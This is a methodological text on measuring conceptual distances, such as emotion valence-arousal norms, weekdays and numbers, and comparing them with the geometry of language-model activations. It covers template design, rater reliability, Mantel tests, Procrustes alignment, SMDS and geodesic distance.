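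Filling the gap in "Anna was sad because she had lost her ___" with 100 different nouns quickly produces 100 sad texts. These texts share a name, a sentence structure, a length and the idea of loss, so treating them as 100 independent examples is false replication.

Suppose again that T = 100, with 80 units from the template and 20 from the word in the gap. With k templates and n texts in total, divided equally among the templates, the nuisance variance of the centroid is

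80/k + 20/n

One template with 100 fillings gives 80.2, equivalent to about 1.25 independent texts. Ten templates with ten fillings each give 8.2, equivalent to about 12 independent texts. A hundred separately written texts give 1. After the first few fillings, nearly all further improvement has to come from new templates.

The template's effect on the measured distance depends on whether each value has its own templates (nested) or all values share the same ones (crossed). If joy and sadness each have their own template, the templates add 160 to the expected squared distance, so a true squared distance of 4 appears as about 164. Splitting the fillings at random doesn't remove this, because both halves contain the same templates. The researcher has to keep each template entirely within one half, which requires at least two templates for each value.

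If joy and sadness share one template, its contribution cancels under the additive model, and the distance between them is correct for that template. But the researcher has no evidence that the distance would be the same in another template. The same caution applies to stories that a language model generates from a single prompt and to sentences from one book. A study should therefore report how many independent templates, authors or sources each value has, as well as the number of texts.

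### Forty words in a hundred contexts

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used both natural contexts and templates in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. The values they compared are words, which they call concepts, such as "belief", "hope", "road" and "carpet". They chose 40 words spread roughly evenly over human ratings of concreteness, from 1.19 for "belief" to 4.96 for "carpet" on a five-point scale. For each word they took 100 passages from Wikipedia, 4,000 in all. They varied the word's position in the passage and excluded passages that began with it, because a left-to-right language model has no context for the first word.

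This design is nested because "belief" and "carpet" appear in different passages. It suits the question Hu and colleagues studied, which was whether two models represent the same contexts of a word as similar. They mostly did, and a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs of models. The data are less suitable for measuring the distance from "belief" to "carpet", because the two centroids would also reflect the different subjects of the articles.

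To compare words with each other, Hu and colleagues switched to a crossed design, in which every word appears in the same six templates. One is neutral ("Thinking of the following concept: ..."), and the other five direct attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the neutral template's activation from each of the other five. Under the additive model, this cancels the word's contribution and leaves only the effect of changing the template, so for a given template the difference should be the same vector for every word.

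The words moved in different directions. In four models from different families, the squared angle between a word's movement and the average direction averaged between 0.43 and 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to typical angles of about 38° to 50°. The additive model predicts 0°, and unrelated movements would give about 90°. Hu and colleagues emphasise that no single direction describes the effect of context, but the angles also imply a substantial shared movement, so the additive model is partly right here but leaves out a lot.

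The departures from the average direction were systematic. Hu and colleagues used a separate set of about 1,000 words, balanced so that concreteness and lexical density were almost uncorrelated (−0.018) and their effects could be told apart. Lexical density measures how similar a word is to other words in an older model of word meanings. Words with higher density moved less (rank correlations from −0.22 to −0.32), and the movements of more concrete words stayed closer to the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41). Patterns of movement in one model also helped to predict the movements of held-out words in three others, which would be unlikely if the departures were only noise.

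These correlations are modest, and they concern single words rather than whole texts that express an emotion. But emotion words are often abstract ("hope" has a concreteness of 1.25), so the centroids of emotions may depend more on the choice of contexts than the centroids of roads and carpets do. Hu and colleagues also used only one template sentence for each kind of context, so the effect of thinking about feelings can't be separated from the effect of that sentence's wording, no matter how many words they put into the template.

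### Seven relations in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations between words, such as antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. They used 50 prompts for each combination of seven relations and three formats, or 1,050 in total. The formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. An antonym prompt in the open-ended English format gave five pairs, such as "resistant" and "susceptible", followed by a new word whose antonym the model had to supply.

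Researchers selected a few attention heads, the components in each layer that pass information between tokens, in two ways. For function vectors, they chose the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer when their activations were transplanted into prompts with scrambled examples. For concept vectors, they chose the heads whose outputs were most similar for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads for function vectors and the top 20 for concept vectors did not overlap.

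Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors within a format were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. If Opiełka and colleagues had used a nested design, with antonyms only in multiple-choice questions and synonyms only in open-ended ones, they would have found the two relations far apart and could have mistaken a difference in format for a difference in meaning. The average of two vectors of equal length at right angles is 45° away from each, so a centroid averaged over both formats doesn't describe the representation in either.

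The concept vectors formed groups by relation across all three formats. This is partly because of how Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads, and the vectors kept some trace of format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format. Stronger evidence comes from steering on separate prompts, which mixed antonym pairs with translations into French. In one example, the model had to complete "salty" and, before steering, gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

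| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with that bracket, so the function vector from those prompts had carried over part of their layout. Averaging over 50 prompts couldn't remove it, because the prompts had different words but the same layout.

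Opiełka and colleagues also tried a second multiple-choice layout, in which the model answered with a word instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the letter answers weren't the cause. Another 50 prompts in the original layout could not have shown this, because they would all have had letter answers too.

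## Where conceptual distances come from

Researchers can write down the conceptual distances between days of the week themselves, but for emotions they have to ask people, and the answers depend on the question.

### What a metric requires

In Modell and colleagues' definition of a concept, the distance between values must be symmetric, equal zero only between a value and itself, and obey the triangle inequality (going through a third value is never shorter). Straight-line distances between centroids are always symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Human judgments of similarity may do neither, as the psychologist Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Of the 69 students he asked, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed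 between the groups. On average, students gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

Tversky explained the asymmetry by treating things as sets of features. The similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ·f(shared features) − α·f(features only a has) − β·f(features only b has)

where f measures how prominent the features are. People pay more attention to the thing they are asked about, so α is larger than β. Suppose the two countries share features worth 4, North Korea has 2 of its own and China has 5, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 1.6 − 1 = 1.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.4 = −0.4.

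When people are asked how similar the two countries are to each other, Tversky expects α and β to be equal. With both at 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 in either order, which is also the average of 1.4 and −0.4. A researcher who needs a symmetric distance can ask how similar two concepts are to each other, or average the results from the two orders. Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, but not as a general law.

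Tversky's counterexample to the triangle inequality is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba (geography) and Cuba to Russia (politics, in 1977), but Jamaica is not at all similar to Russia. If people rate these dissimilarities 2, 3 and 9, the inequality fails because 9 is more than 2 + 3. Adding 4 to every rating gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy the inequality because 13 equals 6 + 7. This is allowed because rating scales have no natural zero, but it changes the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest from 4.5 to about 2.2. Claims about ratios of distances therefore need a scale with a natural zero.

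The three conditions also rule out very little. They allow joy to be as far from contentment as from despair because, as Tversky points out, a distance of 1 between any two different things satisfies all of them.

### Definitions, measurements and trees

Some distances follow from a definition. Monday and Thursday are three days apart on the calendar, and this doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. But the definition may leave out something important about the values. Friday and Saturday are one day apart, just like Tuesday and Wednesday, but for many people the weekend starts on Saturday. If a model places Friday and Saturday further apart, it may have learned this real difference, which the calendar distance ignores.

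Physical measurement can supply the distances between places, but the researcher has to convert coordinates to distances correctly. At the latitude of Oslo, a degree of longitude is only about half as long as a degree of latitude, so treating the two as equal stretches the map from east to west. For other concepts, the physical quantity may not match the distance the researcher wants. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum but look fairly similar, so wavelength is a poor measure of distance between perceived colours. Colour scientists built spaces such as CIELAB, based partly on human judgments, so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences in perceived colour.

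For species, a researcher can measure distance by counting steps in a tree, but the count depends on how finely each branch is divided. In the toy tree from earlier, rat to whale is two steps and whale to fish is three. Inserting "rodent" between "rat" and "mammal" makes both distances three, although nothing about the animals has changed. Giving each branch a length, such as the time since two lineages split, avoids this problem if reliable dates exist.

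### Numbers as values and as strings

A concept can have several distances, even when each is exactly defined. The numbers 19 and 20, for example, are adjacent in value but have no digits in common as strings. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) compares distances between strings with distances between values. Edit distance is the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other. The paper's log-linear distance between values reflects how people tell large numbers apart less finely than small ones. Apart from a tiny constant that handles zero, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger.

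| Numbers | Difference | Log-linear distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 19 and 10 | 9 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 899 and 999 | 100 | 0.10 | 1 |

Marjieh and colleagues asked six language models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair. On average, log-linear distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. These percentages changed with the notation in the prompt. When they wrote the numbers as integers in programming notation, such as int(19), log-linear distance explained 65% and edit distance 16%. When they wrote them as strings, such as str(19), log-linear distance explained 41% and edit distance 31%.

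Linear probes could also recover both distances from the activations of one of the models, Llama-3.1-8b. The probe for log-linear distance was more accurate (correlation 0.92, against 0.65 for edit distance). The digits also influenced decisions. Asked whether a test tube at 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to a required 785, a model that compared digits would pick 685, which differs from 785 in only one digit. Llama-3.1-8b gave the digit-based answer to 37% of such three-digit questions, and GPT-4o to 0.02%.

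When a study feeds a model single emotion words, researchers could mistake similar spelling for similar meaning. "Contentment" is four single-letter edits from "resentment" but nine from "calm", which is closer in meaning. The risk is much lower with whole stories that never name the emotion.

### The model's own reports

Marjieh and colleagues wanted to know how models treat numbers, so the models' own ratings are suitable data. But a researcher who used such ratings as the conceptual distance would be comparing a model with itself.

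Suppose a model has the same activations for boredom and serenity and, when asked, rates them as identical. The reported distance and the distance between the centroids are then both zero, so they match perfectly, even though people would call one emotion unpleasant and the other pleasant. The match shows that the model's answers agree with its activations, but it can't show that the model has arranged emotions correctly, because any error the two share counts as agreement. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by claiming only that activations contain information about the rating the model will give.

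Circularity can also be partial. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) places psychological constructs on axes for valence, arousal and dominance in an embedding space learned from text. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes collecting valence and arousal estimates from ChatGPT-4o, with human ratings of single words to help choose the instructions. Neither method uses the activations of the model that a later study might probe, but if that model learned from similar text, it may have the same errors. Researchers who use such estimates should check a sample against new human ratings, because published ratings may have been in the language model's training data.

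### Asking people to compare pairs

The most direct way to measure conceptual distance from human judgments is to ask people how similar two values are. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which dimensions matter, so people can rate fear and anger as different even though both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

The amount of work grows quickly with the number of values, because n values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Russell's 28 emotion words make 378 pairs, which is manageable, but the 13,915 words that Warriner and colleagues studied would make about 97 million.

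It can also be hard to tell what people based their similarity judgments on. In Tversky's study, 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, and another 40 listed each vehicle's features. Similarity correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of features that only one vehicle in the pair had. People comparing emotion words might consider how common a word is or how formal it sounds, and a researcher studying emotion would want neither to affect the distance.

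### Norms for valence and arousal

Rating each word separately takes far fewer ratings than rating every pair. Psychologists average these ratings into tables called norms. A researcher can treat a word's average ratings as coordinates and compute the distance between any two words, though words with the same coordinates then count as identical.

Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) date from 1999. According to *Emosaic* (2020), they cover 1,034 words, which people rated for valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales, using pictograms.

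Warriner and colleagues extended this approach to 13,915 words. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reproduces their instructions to raters, who rated how they felt while reading each word. It reports 419 raters for valence and 448 for arousal, aged 16 to 87, most of them women, native English speakers and college graduates. On the original valence scale, 1 meant happy and 9 unhappy. Warriner and colleagues later reversed the numbers, so anyone who combines old and new files should check the direction of the scale in each.

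The NRC-VAD lexicon, from the National Research Council Canada, used a different task. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, showed people four words at a time and asked which was associated with the most happiness, pleasure and so on, and which with the least. More than 1,000 native English speakers rated valence, and a similar number rated arousal. Each word appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgments. A word's score is the share of judgments in which people picked it as highest minus the share in which they picked it as lowest. For example, a word picked as highest 30 times and as lowest twice in 48 judgments scores 28/48, or 0.58 on the scale from −1 to 1.

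*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 35,000 words and phrases rated on seven-point scales and merged them with the old entries. The current lexicon therefore mixes two rating methods, so the distance between an old word and a new one may partly reflect the change of method.

A common test of reliability is to split the ratings at random into two halves, compute every word's score from each half and correlate the two sets of scores.

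| | Warriner and colleagues | NRC-VAD, first version | NRC-VAD, 2025 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 13,915 | 20,007 | about 35,000 |
| Task | Rate own feeling, 1 to 9 | Pick highest and lowest of four | Rate association, −3 to 3 |
| Judgments per entry | About 20 | At least 48 | About 8 |
| Reliability, valence | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reliability, arousal | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The figures for the 2025 additions are unusually high for eight raters. This may be partly because the instructions told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. Guessing the consensus makes ratings more alike, but it doesn't make them a more accurate record of anyone's feelings.

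High reliability also doesn't mean that two sets of norms measure the same thing. Noise in both sets lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For arousal, the ratings of the shared words have a reliability of 0.69 in one set and 0.91 in the other, so the two sets would correlate at about 0.79 if the true correlation were 1. (The expected correlation would be higher if the reliabilities describe only half the raters.) Mohammad found 0.62. For valence, the expected correlation is 0.93, and he found 0.81. The two sets therefore differ by more than noise, especially on arousal. One plausible reason is that reading "homicide", which is near the top of NRC-VAD for arousal, may not make a reader feel very activated.

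### Six distances between four emotions

In NRC-VAD, on the scale from −1 to 1, "contentment" has a valence of 0.75 and an arousal of 0.22, while "sadness" has a valence of −0.90 and an arousal of −0.42. The straight-line distance between them is √(1.65² + 0.64²), or about 1.77. Nearly all of it comes from valence, so the weight given to arousal hardly matters for this pair.

It matters more for some other emotions. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) uses an older set of coordinates from Russell and Mehrabian (1977), with anger at (−0.51, 0.59), joy at (0.81, 0.51), sadness at (−0.63, −0.27) and surprise at (0.40, 0.67). The last column of the table shows the distances after doubling every difference in arousal.

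| Pair | Equal weights | Arousal doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and surprise | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Anger and sadness | 0.87 | 1.72 |
| Anger and surprise | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Anger and joy | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Sadness and surprise | 1.39 | 2.14 |
| Sadness and joy | 1.64 | 2.12 |

Anger's nearest neighbour is sadness when the dimensions are weighted equally, but surprise when arousal differences are doubled. The other three emotions keep their nearest neighbours. Multiplying arousal differences by just 1.06 is enough to cause the switch. Warriner and colleagues' averages use about 20 ratings per word, which leaves an error of roughly 0.18 in the difference between two words' arousal. If these coordinates are as uncertain, we can't tell from them which emotion is closer to anger.

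Weighting valence and arousal equally is also a choice, since one unit of valence may not matter as much as one unit of arousal. A researcher could rescale both dimensions to have the same spread across the dataset, or give less weight to the less reliable one. Perhaps the best reason for a particular weighting is that it predicts people's similarity ratings for pairs of emotions in separately collected data. Choosing the weights that best match the model's activations would make the distance depend on the activations it is meant to test.

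Whether to include dominance is also a decision about weights, because leaving it out gives it a weight of zero. In the same set of coordinates, anger and fear are only 0.25 apart on valence and arousal. Anger is high in dominance (0.25) and fear is low (−0.43), so including dominance increases the distance to 0.73. But dominance correlates with valence, at 0.49 in the first version of NRC-VAD and 0.72 in Warriner and colleagues' norms, so a distance that uses both partly counts valence twice. *Ousiometrics* (2021) responds to this overlap by proposing power, danger and structure as axes instead.

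The source of the coordinates can affect distances as much as the weights do. The NRC-VAD coordinates for sadness are 0.31 away from those in the older set, which is further than anger is from fear on valence and arousal.

### Labels and texts

All these coordinates are for words, but probing datasets usually contain sentences or stories, and a text labelled "anger" may not have the same valence and arousal as the word "anger". For example, a cold letter of complaint and a story about a shouting match could both have this label. If readers rated the letter at (−0.5, 0.1) and the story at (−0.6, 0.9), the two texts would be 0.81 apart, but using the label's coordinates for both would make the distance zero.

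Researchers often use the coordinates of the label words because few texts have ratings of their own. *Dimensional Emotion Detection from Categorical Emotion* (2019) trains a model to predict valence, arousal and dominance from sentences that have only emotion labels, using the NRC-VAD scores of the label words. With this approach, a dataset with 12 labels has only 12 different concept values, however many texts it contains.

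If people label the same item differently, a researcher can average the labels' coordinates, which is one of the conversions that *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* defines. As with averaged word ratings, the result can be a nearly neutral value that nobody chose. This can happen when half the readers of a wedding story answer joy and half answer sadness. The paper avoids this by keeping a distribution over the valence-arousal plane, which can have one peak at joy and another at sadness.

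*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) instead scores a social media post by averaging the NRC-VAD ratings of its words. This gives different texts different values without new raters, but it ignores how the words combine. The rating for "angry" counts toward the score of "I was never angry with her", even though the sentence denies anger. A story about an eviction may score as near neutral because it contains no strongly emotional words.

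A researcher can use the coordinates of the label words for a claim about labels, for example that the centroid for "anger" texts is closer to the "fear" centroid than to the "contentment" centroid. This still assumes that the average text with each label lies near the label word's position. Claims about individual texts, or about a continuous surface of valence and arousal, need ratings of the texts themselves.

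### How far people agree about texts

Rating texts introduces noise of its own. A usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Alpha is 1 if all raters agree on every text, and 0 if two ratings of the same text differ as much, on average, as two ratings picked at random from all the texts.

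*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for two collections. EmoBank, which has 10,062 sentences from sources such as letters, newspapers, fiction and travel guides, has an alpha of 0.34 for valence and 0.25 for arousal. A collection of 2,895 Facebook posts has 0.72 for valence and 0.82 for arousal. EmoBank's alpha could be lower even if its raters were just as careful. When most sentences in a collection are emotionally mild, their true values are close together, so the same small disagreements between raters give a lower alpha.

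Low agreement between raters limits how strongly any measure can be expected to correlate with their ratings. Alpha is approximately the reliability of a single rating, and averaging k independent ratings raises the reliability to kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). By the formula for noisy correlations, even a perfect measure of the true value has an expected correlation with the ratings of at most the square root of their reliability.

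| Texts and scale | Alpha | Cap with one rating per text | Cap with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank, arousal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| EmoBank, valence | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Facebook, valence | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Facebook, arousal | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

For an arousal probe, a correlation of 0.45 with single EmoBank ratings is 90% of the highest correlation possible, but the same correlation with the Facebook ratings would be weak.

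Lyngbaek and colleagues scored the texts along a direction in a sentence model's embeddings. Their scores correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.36 in EmoBank and 0.65 in the Facebook posts. If both collections averaged five ratings per text, dividing these correlations by the caps would give about 0.46 and 0.66, so rater noise would explain some of the gap but not most of it. For valence, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70, despite the large difference in alpha. The 0.71 is above the cap for single EmoBank ratings, so averaging over raters had probably already removed much of the noise.

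Noise in the ratings also makes texts look too far apart, just as nuisance variation does for centroids. With one rating per text, the average squared difference in rated arousal is 1/α times the true value, or four times the true value when α is 0.25. With five ratings per text, it is still 1.6 times the true value. The split-half estimate also works here if the researcher divides the raters instead of the texts and the raters' errors are independent.

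## Comparing conceptual distance with distance inside the model

A researcher who has a conceptual distance for every pair of values and a centroid for every value can check whether the conceptual geometry agrees with the geometry of the centroids. The simplest check is to correlate the two tables of distances. Other methods align the two geometries, or test which of several candidate shapes fits the activations best.

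### Correlating two tables of distances

The seven weekdays form 21 pairs, so there are 21 conceptual distances and 21 distances between centroids. The researcher lists both in the same order and correlates them. Pearson's correlation is 1 whenever one list is an exact, increasing linear function of the other, so changing the units or adding a constant to every distance in a list doesn't affect it. A correlation of 1 therefore doesn't show that the distances are proportional. A rank correlation of 1 requires only that both lists put the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest.

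Distances in a model can correlate moderately with conceptual distances even when the model leaves out an entire dimension of the concept. Suppose eight emotions lie evenly around Russell's circle and a model represents their valence but not their arousal, so that excitement and contentment have identical activations. The distances in the model still correlate at 0.51 with the straight-line distances on the circle. The researcher would notice that arousal is missing only by also comparing the model's distances with differences in valence alone, which gives a correlation of 1.

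### Testing a correlation by shuffling labels

Russell's 28 emotion words give 378 pairwise distances, but these are not independent because they are all computed from the same 28 centroids. If the texts for boredom happen to share a topic, the boredom centroid moves and all 27 of its distances change together. A standard significance test would treat the 378 pairs as independent observations, so a correlation of 0.11 would count as significant at the 5% level.

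A valid test, called the Mantel test, shuffles the words instead of the pairs. The researcher keeps the model's table fixed, reassigns the 28 words at random to the rows and columns of the conceptual table, and recomputes the correlation. If the words were unrelated to the positions of the centroids, every assignment would be equally likely. Each shuffled table also keeps the dependence between distances that share a word. If 24 of 9,999 shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (24 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0025.

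When a concept has few values, the test can't give a small p-value however good the match is. Excitement, distress, depression and contentment form a square on Russell's circle. There are only three ways to place four labels on a square if rotations and reflections count as the same, so the p-value can't go below 1/3. The seven weekdays have 5,040 orders, 14 of which give the same table as the correct order, so the minimum is 1/360.

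A low p-value shows that the labels are related to the distances, but the relation may not come from how the model represents the emotions. If the most extreme emotions also have the fewest texts, noise makes their centroids look too far from the others, and the correlation rises even if the model represents all the emotions identically. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct this bias, so the distances should be free of it before the test.

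### Aligning two maps

Procrustes analysis compares positions instead of distances. Let xᵢ be the position of value i on a map of the centroids and zᵢ its position on the conceptual map. The method finds the scale s, rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖s·R·xᵢ + t − zᵢ‖²

Most versions also allow reflections. The remaining error, divided by the total squared spread of the conceptual map, is 0 for a perfect match.

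For the square of four emotions, the error is 0 if the model's map is three times as large and turned by 90°. If the map stretches valence to twice the length of arousal, the error is 10%. If the map has the right proportions but swaps excitement and contentment, the error is 75%. With more emotions, the error at each point helps to show which emotions are out of place, while a single correlation can't.

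Both maps need the same number of dimensions, so the researcher must reduce centroids of 4,096 numbers to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the centroids vary most. If they vary mostly by topic, the map will show topics and match the conceptual map poorly, even if other directions contain the emotions. The researcher could instead choose the directions that best predict valence and arousal, but then the map resembles the conceptual one partly because it was built to. The comparison should then use emotions that were not used to choose the directions, and a shuffle test should choose the directions again after every shuffle.

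### Testing candidate shapes with SMDS

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) searches the activations for directions in which a proposed shape appears. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start with a label y for each prompt, such as a date as a fraction of the year, and an ideal distance d between labels. They then look for a matrix W that reduces each activation to three numbers and makes this loss small:

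loss = Σ over pairs i < j of [ ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² ]²

Minimising the loss directly is slow, so the method approximates the solution in two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling first turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates for each label on the ideal shape. A linear regression with a penalty on large weights then predicts those coordinates from the activations. For a circle, this amounts to a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the date's angle.

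The score is the stress on prompts that the regression didn't use:

S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ) )² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A perfect fit has a stress, S, of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher numbers mean a better fit. The table gives their main candidates, with two pairs of labels as examples.

| Shape | d(yᵢ, yⱼ), with δ = the difference between the labels | Labels 0.4 and 0.5 | Labels 0.1 and 0.9 |
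|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic line | difference between log yᵢ and log yⱼ | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.31 | 1.90 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Cluster | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each prompt describes three people doing the same thing at different times and ends with a question such as who did it first. The five datasets cover dates, times of day, durations, frequencies, and twentieth-century events. Three variants keep the dates or times but ask about the season, the part of the day, or whether the month is warm or cold. The main models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with two or three billion parameters. Tiblias and colleagues also tested the versions without instruction tuning and two larger Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

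The time expressions were sampled uniformly, for example from all 365 days of the year. The labels can still be uneven, because each label is the date of the person who is the correct answer. When the question asks for the earliest of three dates, and the dates are drawn independently from the whole year, the label would fall in the second half only one time in eight. In the published examples for this question, the three dates are within about a month of each other, which makes the problem much smaller. For durations, each of the 38 expressions on the list is equally likely to be sampled, but more than half of them last a month or less, although the list goes up to four years.

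These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without two further variants of the curved shapes:

| Labels | Line | Log line | Semicircle | Circle | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Times of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | **1.21** | 0.89 |
| Durations | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Events | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Seasons | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | **6.85** |
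| Warm or cold month | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 0.00 | 6.31 |

The logarithmic line was the best fit for how often something happens, while parts of the day formed clusters. Results were mostly the same in the other instruction-tuned models. The best shape also depends on the question. The same kind of dates form a circle when the task is to identify who came first, but clusters when it is to find the only person who did something in spring.

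Tiblias and colleagues warn that competing shapes often get similar scores. On dates, the circle has a stress of 10.4% and the semicircle 11.7%, even though the circle puts 31 December next to 1 January and the semicircle puts them as far apart as possible. One reason is that both distances grow with the gap between dates up to half a year, which covers three quarters of the pairs when dates are evenly spread. A dataset needs enough pairs from opposite ends of the year to tell the shapes apart.

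The result for warm and cold months is an extreme case, because any distance that separates two clusters fits them equally well. The circle scored 0, probably because it treats labels of 0 and 1 as the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such features. They also note that their duration labels are spaced roughly logarithmically, so the logarithmic line may come from the dataset instead of the models.

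In ten-fold cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three. The researchers then repeated the test on 500 new samples drawn with replacement from the same data, and found a clear winner for every task except warm and cold months. This shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts. But neither the 500 samples nor the 378 pairs are independent observations, and with enough samples almost any difference becomes significant. New prompts with different wording would be stronger evidence.

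When the labels were shuffled as a control, the circle's score on dates in the 3B Llama model fell from 1.93 to 1.00, close to the 0.97 that points placed at random around a circle would get. This supports the basic finding, since SMDS doesn't produce a circle when the labels are unrelated to the model's activations. The control doesn't help to choose between a circle and a semicircle, because shuffling destroys both.

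### Straight-line and geodesic distance

The formula for the circle measures the straight line, or chord, between two points, because stress compares straight-line distances. Geodesic distance instead follows the manifold. If the weekdays lie evenly on a circle with a radius of 1, the two distances are:

| Days apart | Along the circle | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
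| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 |

The arcs are in the ratio 1:2:3, the same as the calendar distances. The chords are in the ratio 1:1.80:2.25, so a researcher who measured only straight lines might conclude that the model compresses long intervals. This difference hardly lowers the correlation, which is 0.99 between the chords and the calendar distances over the 21 pairs.

A researcher can estimate a geodesic without knowing the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. With all seven days present, this gives 0.87, 1.74 and 2.60, which restores the ratio of 1:2:3. Modell and colleagues use this method and warn about short-circuits. If two distant parts of a curve pass close to each other, one wrong link can make a long route look short. They use as few neighbours as possible while keeping all the points connected.

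### When small steps determine long distances

Modell and colleagues also give a reason why distance along the manifold should match conceptual distance. They scale every representation to length 1 and assume that the values and their representations φ(z) correspond one to one and continuously. They then make a hypothesis about nearby values only. Whenever d(z, z′) is below some threshold ε,

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²)

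where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. In other words, cosine similarity depends only on conceptual distance when that distance is small, and it falls as the values move apart.

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, the squared distance for a small step d is approximately −2g′(0)·d². The step therefore has length √(−2g′(0)) × d. A path consists of many small steps, and adding them up gives the theorem:

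length of the path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path in the concept

The constant is the same for every path, so the shortest route between two values in the concept corresponds to the shortest route on the manifold. If we treat the week as continuous and put it on the unit circle, the constant is 0.90 per day. The theorem doesn't require straight-line distances between distant values to scale by this constant, so a curved manifold can perfectly preserve distances measured along it without preserving straight-line distances.

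This argument requires closely spaced concept values. If the smallest gap between values in a dataset is larger than ε, the hypothesis makes no prediction about any pair in it. A researcher who has only seven weekdays or twelve emotion words has to assume that the concept continues between them.

Modell and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction by correlating estimated geodesic distances with conceptual distances. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97. Cosine similarity tracked calendar distance only for nearby dates, which the hypothesis allows. The geodesic distances matched the conceptual ones only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few principal components, and the components they dropped often had clear structure too.

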